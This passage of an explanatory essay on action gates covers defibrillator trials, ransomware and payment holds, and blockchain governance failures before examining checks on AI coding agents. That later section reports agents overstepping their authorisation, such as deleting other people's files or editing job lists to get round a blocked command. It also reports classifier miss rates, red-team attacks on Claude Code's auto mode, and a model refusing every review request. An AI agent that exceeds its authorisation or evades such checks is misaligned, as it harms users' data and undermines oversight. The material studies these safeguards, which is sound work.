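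Nobody has established why the new settings might save lives. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming*, looked for factors associated with the trial's 71 deaths. Inappropriate treatment was associated with 2.6 times the risk of death, and appropriate shocks with 6.3 times. Patients whose only appropriate treatment was pacing had no detectable increase in risk, although the confidence interval was wide.

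These associations do not show that the treatments caused the deaths. Patients with failing hearts are more likely both to need shocks and to die. Appropriate shocks were also about equally common in all three groups, so they cannot explain much of the difference in deaths. Inappropriate treatment is a more plausible explanation because it differed between the groups, mostly in the use of pacing. Inappropriate pacing affected 104 patients in the conventional group, 20 in the high-rate group and 25 in the delayed group. Inappropriate shocks affected 31, 14 and 15 patients, respectively.

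### Later trials and current practice

ADVANCE III tested a smaller change in 1,902 patients, using devices that counted fast heartbeats instead of seconds. One group's devices required 30 fast beats out of 40 before treatment, and the other's required 18 out of 24. At 188 beats a minute, about the slowest rate that counted as fast, 30 beats take nearly 10 seconds and 18 take about 6. At 250 beats a minute, 30 beats take about 7 seconds. Counting beats is therefore a simple form of graded delay, in which a faster heart rate shortens the wait.

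According to the American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014), the longer count reduced treatments by 37%, from 67 to 42 per 100 patient-years. Hospital admissions also fell. Death rates were similar, at 5.5 and 6.3 per 100 patient-years. Fainting caused by a rhythm disturbance was more common with the longer count, at 3.1 against 1.9, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Cardiac Rhythm News noted that the defibrillator maker Medtronic funded the trial.

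The American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017) reports that a later analysis of 545 ADVANCE III patients with single-chamber devices did find fewer deaths with the longer count. A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence when the trial as a whole showed none, and pooled analyses are more informative. Tan and colleagues (2014) found that settings designed to reduce treatment lowered mortality without an apparent increase in fainting. Physician's Weekly describes another analysis, covering nearly 5,000 patients and 305 deaths, in which longer detection times reduced both deaths and shocks. These pooled analyses include MADIT-RIT, so they do not independently confirm its results.

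European guidelines now recommend waiting before treatment, but for much less than a minute. The *2022 ESC Guidelines for the management of patients with ventricular arrhythmias* (Zeppenfeld, Tfelt-Hansen and colleagues, 2022) set the minimum wait at 6–12 seconds or 30 beats. For patients who have not yet had a dangerous rhythm, they also advise against treating heart rates below 188 beats a minute. Both recommendations have the guidelines' highest grades for strength and quality of evidence.

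Many doctors have kept the older settings. *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery*, by Perrotta, Calò and colleagues, reports that only 14 of 4,021 Italian patients had devices with the full delayed settings. High-rate settings were almost as rare before 2020 but reached 15% of new devices in 2023, after Boston Scientific changed its factory settings. Doctors seldom changed a device's settings later. The designer of any gate should expect most users to keep its default delay.

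### How far the defibrillator result applies elsewhere

MADIT-RIT is unusually good evidence that a gate can wait longer, act less often and leave people no worse off. But waiting worked there because many fast heart rhythms stop by themselves and the others can usually still be treated. Ransomware, by contrast, usually keeps spreading until somebody stops it. An attacker who knew that a gate waited 60 seconds at one level of danger could also try to keep the attack at that level.

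The trial does not establish the best length of delay either. It compared whole sets of settings, so its results don't separate the benefit of the 60-second wait from that of the 12-second wait. The high-rate group did at least as well even though its devices never treated the slower rhythms, so the trial also doesn't show whether waiting a minute to treat those rhythms is better than never treating them.

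Even a good delay will cause some wrongful holds. In an editorial quoted by Stuart, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended waiting for certainty but accepted that this would mean "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias". A designer in another field has to find out how often alarms resolve without action, and how much harm the delay does when they don't. The designer can estimate how often alarms resolve from past records if the system sometimes waited. If it has always acted at once, the designer may need to run the gate on past data or try a short delay where little can go wrong.

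### Choosing a default

Time for checking can run out because a check is slow, a component has failed or a person has not replied. The gate can then act, refuse, hand the decision to somebody else or take a holding action. The designer should choose among these in advance by comparing their expected losses at the probability the gate has reached when time runs out.

In the hospital example, suppose the program can cut off only the backups and the computers that triggered the alarm. This does 10 units of harm whether or not the attack is real, and reduces the loss from a real attack from 210 units to 60. As before, disconnecting the whole network costs 90 units if the alarm is false. The expected losses are:

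| Probability of an attack | Leave connected | Cut off backups and suspect computers | Disconnect everything | Best default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 | 10.6 | 89.1 | Leave connected |
| 7.5% | 15.7 | 14.5 | 83.3 | Holding action |
| 39% | 82.5 | 33.6 | 54.7 | Holding action |
| 84% | 176.0 | 60.3 | 14.6 | Disconnect everything |

The holding action is best between about 7% and 53%. Without it, the program would have to switch from doing nothing to disconnecting the whole hospital at 30%. A limited response that does little harm is most useful in the middle of the range, where either main choice could be a bad mistake.

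A missing verdict can also be evidence. Suppose one check comes back positive, putting the probability of an attack at 7.5%, and the next check never reports. If network faults are the only cause, a missing report is equally likely with or without an attack, and the probability stays the same. But ransomware may disable the monitoring software. If the check fails to report in 30% of real attacks and 2% of false alarms, a missing report has a likelihood ratio of 15 and raises the probability to about 55%, so the program should disconnect everything. If a gate always did nothing when a check failed to report, attackers would have an incentive to disable its checks.

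A wearable defibrillator is a vest for people at temporary risk of dangerous heart rhythms. When it detects one, it gives the patient time to press response buttons, and by default it delivers a shock if the rhythm continues and the patient does not respond. This default makes sense because a patient who can press the buttons still has enough blood reaching the brain to stay conscious, while one who can't may be dying. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) describes a European study of 781 people with these devices. Twenty-two patients held back a total of 47 shocks. About half of those episodes were sustained ventricular rhythms, and the rest came from the upper chambers. Ten patients received appropriate shocks, so at most ten needed the default.

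Michigan's MiDAS system also acted when nobody replied, but an unread questionnaire gave almost no indication of whether a claimant had committed fraud. Whether this default is sensible or indefensible therefore depends on why people fail to answer and what happens to them when they don't.

Handing the decision to a person only postpones the choice of a default, because that person may be unavailable and a real attack continues while they read the alert. The handover therefore needs its own time limit and a final default in case nobody answers. A holding action is often useful as well, to slow the damage while the person decides.

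### Holding actions that limit the damage

A suspicious bank transfer is worth holding because the money can be hard to recover once it leaves. UK banks must normally deliver a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let them delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order.

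To delay a payment, the bank must establish by the end of the next business day that it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the payer. It can use the extra time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, to decide whether to pay. Unless the law forbids it, the bank must also tell the customer about the delay, the reasons and what information would help. It must make or refuse the payment by the deadline.

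The requirement for grounds stops banks from delaying every payment as a precaution. Suppose a fraudster would take all of a £10,000 payment, an investigation would prevent half of such losses, and a delay costs an honest customer £50. Holding the payment is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 1%. Even this low threshold would exclude most payments from being held, because they are far less likely to be fraudulent.

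The regulations also make banks liable for interest and charges that the delay causes. Without this rule, a bank could protect itself against fraud losses at its customers' expense. The rule does not cover every harm, such as losing a house purchase because a payment was late, but it gives the bank some reason to investigate quickly.

In agent software, a transaction buffer can hold a change before it takes effect. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes a system that keeps reversible changes in memory, then either commits them or restores the previous state. Whether a change counts as reversible depends on its route. A file write, for example, is reversible only if it goes through the buffer. The system alone cannot undo an email or a blockchain payment, so these need separate approval. If the system asks a person and time runs out, it refuses by default.

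A buffer alone does not check whether a change is a good idea. In Metere's design, the buffer commits a change once the operation has succeeded and the system has recorded it. A harmful edit can succeed technically, so to work as a gate, the buffer needs a check on the content before it commits. The paper's 27,000 simulated runs tested whether an audit could match the system's records to what had actually changed, and the audit caught every planted fault without a false alarm. Such an audit would help find a failure afterwards, but the runs did not test a content check or measure how much harm buffering prevents.

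Holding actions can also make things worse. In implanted defibrillators, a burst of pacing before a shock may end the dangerous rhythm and make the shock unnecessary. The APPRAISE ATP trial compared this approach with shocks alone in 2,595 patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD–Systematic Evaluation of ATP* (2024) reports that 14.6% of patients in the pacing group received a shock within five years, compared with 19.4% in the shock-only group. But neither the total number of shocks nor the number of deaths differed significantly, and clusters of dangerous rhythms were more than twice as common in the pacing group.

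Pacing ended 54% of the ventricular rhythms and sped up 3.7%. In an older trial it ended about three-quarters, but the older devices waited less time before treatment, so they paced more rhythms that would have stopped anyway. A holding action can look effective if many of the problems it treats resolve by themselves. To measure its effect, a designer needs to compare it with doing nothing.

### Compound and a delay that held up a repair

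Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on changes to the programs. In 2021 a change normally took about a week, with two days for review, three for voting and another two before it took effect. The final delay gave users time to examine an approved change and withdraw their money if they objected.

At the end of September 2021, a change to how Compound distributed COMP rewards introduced an error that let some users claim far too much. About 280,000 COMP, worth more than $80 million, was at risk. The error was soon public, but nobody could stop the payouts, and any repair had to go through the same week-long process. On 3 October, while the repair was still waiting, somebody used a function open to anyone to move about 202,000 more COMP into the faulty program, which put roughly another $65 million at risk.

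The faulty change passed through the review, the vote and the final delay without anybody stopping it, and the same delay then held up the correction. A longer delay would have prevented the error only if somebody had used the time to find the bug. Delaying the repair was clearly harmful, because people could keep claiming tokens until it took effect.

If developers had been able to install any repair immediately, a thief who stole their credentials could have rewritten the programs. A power to pause reward payments would have been much safer, because someone who misused it could have delayed users' rewards but not taken the tokens. Compound could already pause some functions, including new borrowing, but not the distribution of COMP. An emergency power is easier to justify when it can only stop something and stopping does little harm.

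### Beanstalk and a fast path that an attacker could buy

Beanstalk, another project on Ethereum, did have a fast path for changes. A proposal normally needed about a week of voting, but it could take effect after one day if it had at least two-thirds of the votes. Such a large majority was meant to show that members agreed on an emergency measure.

Votes in Beanstalk depended on how much money a person had deposited. On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal that would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. A day later, the attacker used flash loans to borrow about $1 billion in cryptocurrency. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction, or the whole transaction fails. The attacker deposited the borrowed money, gained more than two-thirds of the votes, carried out the proposal and repaid the loans, all in one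 transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

The majority was valid under the rules, but it was no longer evidence that voters agreed. Suppose a genuine emergency proposal would win two-thirds of the votes half the time, and a malicious one only once in 1,000 attempts. Winning would then favour the proposal being genuine by a likelihood ratio of 500. If an attacker can borrow enough votes whenever they are needed, a malicious proposal always wins and the ratio falls to 0.5, so the vote that opens the fast path is twice as likely in an attack as in a genuine emergency.

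The one-day wait did not help because nobody stopped the proposal during it, and the deciding votes did not exist until the last moment. Counting only votes that people had held before the proposal appeared would have blocked the flash loan attack, because money borrowed later could not have changed that count. Compound's voting system already used balances from an earlier point in time. An attacker could still have acquired votes in advance, but would have had to pay for them and hold them while others had a chance to notice.

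### Evidence that can justify skipping the wait

Beanstalk's fast path failed because an attacker could produce the evidence without the condition it was meant to indicate. The best evidence for a fast path is very hard to produce unless the condition is real. For example, an unconscious patient cannot press the button on a wearable defibrillator. An urgent message from a manager is much weaker evidence because a fraudster can easily write one, and fraudsters often claim urgency to make people skip checks.

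The hospital could put decoy files, which no staff member or ordinary program has any reason to change, on several computers. Suppose ransomware encrypts these files in 60% of real attacks, and they change in only one in 1,000 false alarms. A change to them would then have a likelihood ratio of 600. Together with one positive result from the original sensor, it would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to about 98%, provided that the decoy files and the sensor err independently. The program could then disconnect the network without waiting for another check.

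An intruder might deliberately change the decoys to make the hospital disconnect itself. But anyone who can alter files on several of its computers has already broken in, which is an emergency even if no ransomware is running. A fast path that relied on an outside warning by email would be much easier to abuse, because a criminal could trigger it without entering the hospital's network.

The evidence also has to come from a separate source, because a stuck sensor can produce any number of positive results. The decoys would be little better if their alerts passed through the same faulty software. A designer should trace both signals to their sources and look for anything they share, including a person or account that can change both.

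Someone who did not make the decision should review every use of the fast path soon afterwards, and should be able to reverse the action where possible and suspend the fast path if it was wrong. The review should also cover cases where the gate waited and the delay did harm, or the fast path will only become stricter. A fast path that has been right in all of its first 20 uses could still have a true error rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is right at least 99% of the time, at the same confidence level, would take 299 uses without a mistake. Few hospitals will ever disconnect their networks that often, so most of the evidence has to come from drills and recorded attacks.

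## Automatic checks on the actions of AI agents

An AI agent can propose hundreds of actions in a day, so a gate that checks each one has to be fast and use little compute. Designers have tried fixed rules, thresholds on a model's probability, and classifiers that reason about doubtful cases. These checks differ most in the information they use, which largely determines which harmful or unauthorised actions they let through.

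| Check | What it uses | Time per check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The command and the programs or files on the computer | Milliseconds | Valid commands that do the wrong thing |
| Probability and threshold | The task, the step, a reason for it and the current screen | About 1.5 seconds | Unexpected changes on the screen |
| Two-stage classifier | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Probably a few seconds | Actions the user only seems to have authorised, and harm hidden in programs that a command runs |

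### Fixed rules

Althoubi's verifier checks shell commands in three ways. It uses the computer's own command interpreter to find syntax errors, looks up whether the named program is installed, and compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10% of valid ones. The median check takes 2.55 milliseconds, but the first check on a program can take nearly three seconds because the verifier has to build the list of options.

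All 198 wrongful holds came from the option rule, because the verifier had failed to extract a real option from the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only for bad grammar or a missing program, which the verifier can establish exactly, and warning the agent about a suspicious option. This gate never blocks valid commands, but it adds a needless warning to 7% of them.

The share of errors these rules catch depends on the kinds of error an agent makes. The test had equal numbers of four kinds: missing programs, bad grammar, wrong long-form options, and wrong short-form options. The two exact rules caught half of the errors because they catch only the first two kinds. If 90% of an agent's errors were wrong options, the exact rules would catch only 10%, and all three rules together would catch about 92%.

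The safety of a file edit depends on how the agent identifies the place to change. Line numbers and function names can both silently misdirect an edit. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of edits located by function name went to the wrong function because two functions had the same name.

Locating an edit by quoting the surrounding code exactly avoids silent errors but often fails after harmless changes such as new indentation. In files that had changed, this method succeeded in 17.6% of trials. Accepting an approximate match raised the success rate to 97.7%, but the remaining 2.3% of edits silently went to the wrong place. When an edit had several parts, each with less surrounding text to match, the silent error rate rose to 39%. Althoubi's own tool rejects an edit if the quoted text is too short or matches more than one place, and it made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

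These rules test only whether an action is well formed, so they would pass a valid command that deletes a company's only copy of its customer records. Althoubi also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but does not try to get around the check.

Other rules check commands directly for danger, but they can detect only what is visible in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested CARE, a checker that compares commands with dangerous patterns and sends unclear cases to a model. In the test tasks, an innocent-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 69.6% of tasks with CARE and 71.6% without any check.

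### A model's probability and a tuned threshold

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* describes a system that turns recurring office tasks into reusable scripts. A script can go wrong if the computer is not in the expected state, for example if a dialog box covers the button it is about to click. A verifier therefore checks every step that changes something, even if the change is reversible, because a click that doesn't register can leave all the later steps working on the wrong page.

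The verifier bases its yes or no on the task, the proposed step, a short reason for it, the current screen and the steps already completed. The system adds up the probabilities the model gave to the different spellings of each answer, then calculates the share for "no". For example, if "no" has 0.6 and "yes" has 0.2, the share is 0.75. If the model gives neither answer, the step runs by default.

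To set the threshold, the designer works from recorded runs:

1. Run the verifier in "shadow mode", in which it records its probabilities but blocks nothing.
2. Separate the runs that succeeded from those that failed.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the share of successful runs in which the verifier would have blocked at least one step.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps this share within a chosen limit, such as 5%.

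The lowest acceptable threshold is best because it blocks the most steps in the failed runs. Counting whole runs also matters, because a verifier that wrongly blocked 1% of steps would interrupt about 18% of correct 20-step runs if its errors were independent.

This method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the recorded runs show what each threshold does in practice. But it limits only wrongful holds and sets no limit on misses. The researchers prioritized limiting wrongful holds because people expect a working script to run without interruption, and they rely on separate safeguards for irreversible steps. A gate meant mainly to stop dangerous actions should limit misses first.

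The experiments used a threshold of 0.78. That would be the right value if the probabilities were well calibrated and a wrongful hold were about 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful action (0.78/0.22). The researchers produced steps that the verifier should block by running correct scripts from unexpected starting states, which gave only 24 cases.

| Model | Correct runs wrongly blocked | Bad steps missed | Median time |
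|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | At most 8.4% | 17 of 24 (71%) | 1.5 seconds |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4–25.0% | 6 of 24 (25%) | 1.6 seconds |

At the same threshold, one model missed most of the bad steps, and the other interrupted up to a quarter of correct runs. A designer who changes the model therefore has to set the threshold again.

The verifier also relied on explanations of why each step was there. For example, closing a program looks destructive unless the verifier knows that the script is about to edit the program's file. In one large set of scripts, 99.9% of the checked steps had no such explanation, so the researchers had another model write one for each. These explanations make correct steps easier to recognise, but a plausible one could also make a wrong step look sensible.

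### Two stages in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's gate, called auto mode, replaces the approval requests that the agent would otherwise send to its user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. If a project's settings file contains a setting to turn off the checks, the session starts with manual approval instead, so an attacker cannot disable the gate by planting that setting in shared code.

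Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

- Actions that only read or search pass without a check, as do those covered by the user's own narrow permission rules.
- Edits to files inside the project also pass, because programmers can usually review and undo them with version control.
- Shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and the use of outside tools go to the classifier.

The mode suspends permission rules that are too broad. For instance, a rule that allowed every Python command would let the agent do almost anything without the classifier checking it.

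The first stage of the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model looks again at the same information and reasons before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

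| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented data-theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless actions came from employees' ordinary work. The overeager ones were real cases in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what an employee had authorised, and the employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later.

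The second stage checks only actions that the first has flagged, so it cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It can reduce wrongful holds by releasing harmless actions, but it adds misses when it releases dangerous ones. It released about 95% of the harmless actions it received and 11% of the overeager ones. A block therefore became much stronger evidence of danger, with the likelihood ratio rising from 11 to about 208.

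Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 actions, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 wrongful holds and let through about 10 more dangerous actions. The second stage would be worth using if missing a dangerous action were less than about 800 times as bad as a wrongful hold. Most wrongful holds only make the agent try again, but losing a company's database could easily be worse than 800 wrongful holds.

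The first stage alone would also return control to humans too often. In a session with 200 harmless actions, it would wrongly block about 17, close to the session limit of 20. The two stages together would wrongly block fewer than one on average.

The limit on refusals also stops an agent from trying one version of a dangerous action after another. If each version had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 43%. The real chance is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to treat similar versions alike. Each refusal comes with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block.

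#### What the classifier does not see

Anthropic withholds from the classifier both the agent's explanations and the output of the agent's tools, such as the contents of files and web pages. An attacker can plant instructions in this output, and withholding it keeps the classifier from following them. A separate detector scans the output for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

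The drawback of withholding tool output from the classifier is that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or invented it. Anthropic tested two alternatives. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the commands, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses but made it block actions that users had plainly requested.

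Agents that delegate work create a similar problem, because the second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from a user. The classifier therefore checks the task at the moment of delegation, when it can still compare the task with what the real user wanted.

#### Anthropic's explanation of the misses and its later changes

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated weak evidence as the user's agreement. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

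By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies" to the classifier's rules. These are actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user seems to have said. The system also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private, and shows the classifier any unsaved work before a command that might discard it.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked the classifier before and after some of these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These attacks were invented and deliberately malicious, so the 7% does not replace the 17% for ordinary overeager actions.

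Another test that Anthropic commissioned provides less evidence about the gate. None of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the checks switched off, so the models resisted almost all of the attacks without the gate.

### Tests with ambiguous requests

The first independent test found many more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (April 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or branches (separate lines of work on a program). Some requests named the exact target. Others were vague. In one, the user remarked that old jobs for a range of tickets needed attention, but similar jobs belonged to somebody else. Of the 253 changes the agent attempted, 142 affected targets the benchmark did not permit.

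| | Misses | Wrongful holds |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The file edits exposed a weakness in the tiers, which sort actions by the tool the agent uses, although the consequences matter more. The simulated systems kept their lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited the list instead, which had the same effect. Reviewing an edit later does not help if the edit has already deleted somebody's data.

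Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from everyday work in which someone had noticed the agent going too far.

The classifier was stricter when the stakes were higher, but not much better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones. When requests concerned live systems instead of test systems, overall misses fell from 88% to 75%, but wrongful holds rose from 9% to 35%.

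#### When nobody has stated the rule

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for the misses. This later study used the same 128 tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code, along with OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents proposed 143 forbidden actions, of which 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership.

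The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and had the gates judge the same recorded actions again:

| Gate | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | Wrongful holds, original request | Wrongful holds, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures for misses come from only 24 actions, and the gate missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on three separate occasions with the original requests. But the improvement is much larger than that variation, and both kinds of error fell, which changing a threshold alone cannot achieve.

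Using a stronger model did not make up for the lack of a clear rule. In Codex, a stronger OpenAI model missed 82 of 84 forbidden actions, while the usual one missed 77. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5 because the model refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when its classifier gives no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful holds rose from 23 to 134.

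Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees. One of the company's examples of an action to block is cancelling the job whose name most resembles what the user asked for. Under that rule, the classifier should have held many of these actions because it could not determine whether they were allowed. Asking the user would often be the best response. Yang and colleagues also recommend this, though they did not measure how often it would interrupt people.

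Withholding tool output from the classifier becomes more of a problem once the rule is clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier list. When the rule was stated, showing the classifier the output reduced misses on such commands from 60% to 4% across ten model settings. Without the rule, showing the output did not reduce misses overall. A safer compromise may be to look up the owner separately and give the classifier only that fact, much as Anthropic now does with unsaved work.

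An automatic check can rate an action as poorly authorised and still let it through. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's checker rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

Stating the rule also changed what the agents did. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules included, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But these rules were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key. Real users will forget some of their rules, so a gate will still have to handle the cases that the missing rules would have covered.

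### Checking what a command actually does

Clear permission is not enough if the gate cannot determine what a command will do. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but its effect depends on a file in the project, and in some projects it may delete the source code as well. A check that reads only the command cannot detect the difference.

Wu and colleagues built a gate called Caper that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace, without network access. Caper records which files the command changes, which passwords or keys it reads and where it tries to connect. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves the command, the changes become permanent and the agent receives the output. If the model refuses it, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason. Caper thus adds a check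 on content to the kind of transaction buffer that Metere proposed.

The researchers tested it on the tasks with hidden deletions and overwriting. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command but a safe tool.

| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model with the conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
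| The same model with its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, a strict model prevented much of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but left the wrongful holds unchanged. The result for auto mode does not measure the version Anthropic's customers use, because the test used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. But even a better classifier would have difficulty telling a dangerous command from its harmless twin when the two look identical.

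It also matters who judges a command's effects. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, shows the agent what its command changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks.

With Caper's report, the median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it, and the isolated run added about half a second for an approved command. A malicious program could still evade the check by detecting the isolated copy or delaying its damage. Emails and payments cannot be rehearsed this way, so the gate has to approve or block them without evidence of their effects, or refer them to a person.

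## Human approval as a gate

When an automatic check cannot settle whether an action should go ahead, designers usually have the system ask a person. The person may know things that aren't in the computer's records. But people often answer many such requests a day while doing other work, and several studies published in 2026 suggest that they miss a lot.

### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer's most useful asset is knowledge of what the user wants. In the tests with ambiguous requests, a user could have supplied the missing rule, such as deleting only their own files, in a few words. The owner of a file also has the authority to approve its deletion, while a classifier can only estimate whether the owner would. A reviewer may also know the context. For example, a hospital technician might recognise an alarm as the result of that night's planned maintenance.

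Developers seem to rely on their own judgment mainly to check whether an agent is doing what they intended. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. When asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

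Claude Code's usage figures show a similar difference. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because the user may prefer another approach. But users can judge better than anyone whether a plan is what they wanted, whereas to judge a shell command they have to work out what it will do. It therefore makes sense to have people review the plan and leave most individual commands to automatic checks.

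### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic also commissioned a controlled test of human approval, which it published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

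Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give these combinations:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Approval from such a reviewer is very weak evidence that a command is safe. Since testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, their approval could lower the odds that a command was dangerous by 14% at most. Adding the testers to auto mode as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just 5% of the ones auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked.

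Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they refused about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, but the testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been clicking through quickly from the start.

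The test has other limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and little of the knowledge that makes a user's judgement valuable. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product, and it did not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused. The commands were obviously dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch, and auto mode did much worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues gave it. The study is good evidence that people overlook obvious danger in a stream of routine requests, but it does not establish that a classifier is better at judging what a user wants.

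Anthropic supported its case with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

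### What repetition and time pressure take away

Many developers admit to paying little attention to permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said of having three hours to deliver some work, "I'm not going to read anything." Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Both figures may be too low, since people describe their own habits generously.

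Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who did not (43%), even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. This gap may have another cause, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about the risks will make them read more carefully.

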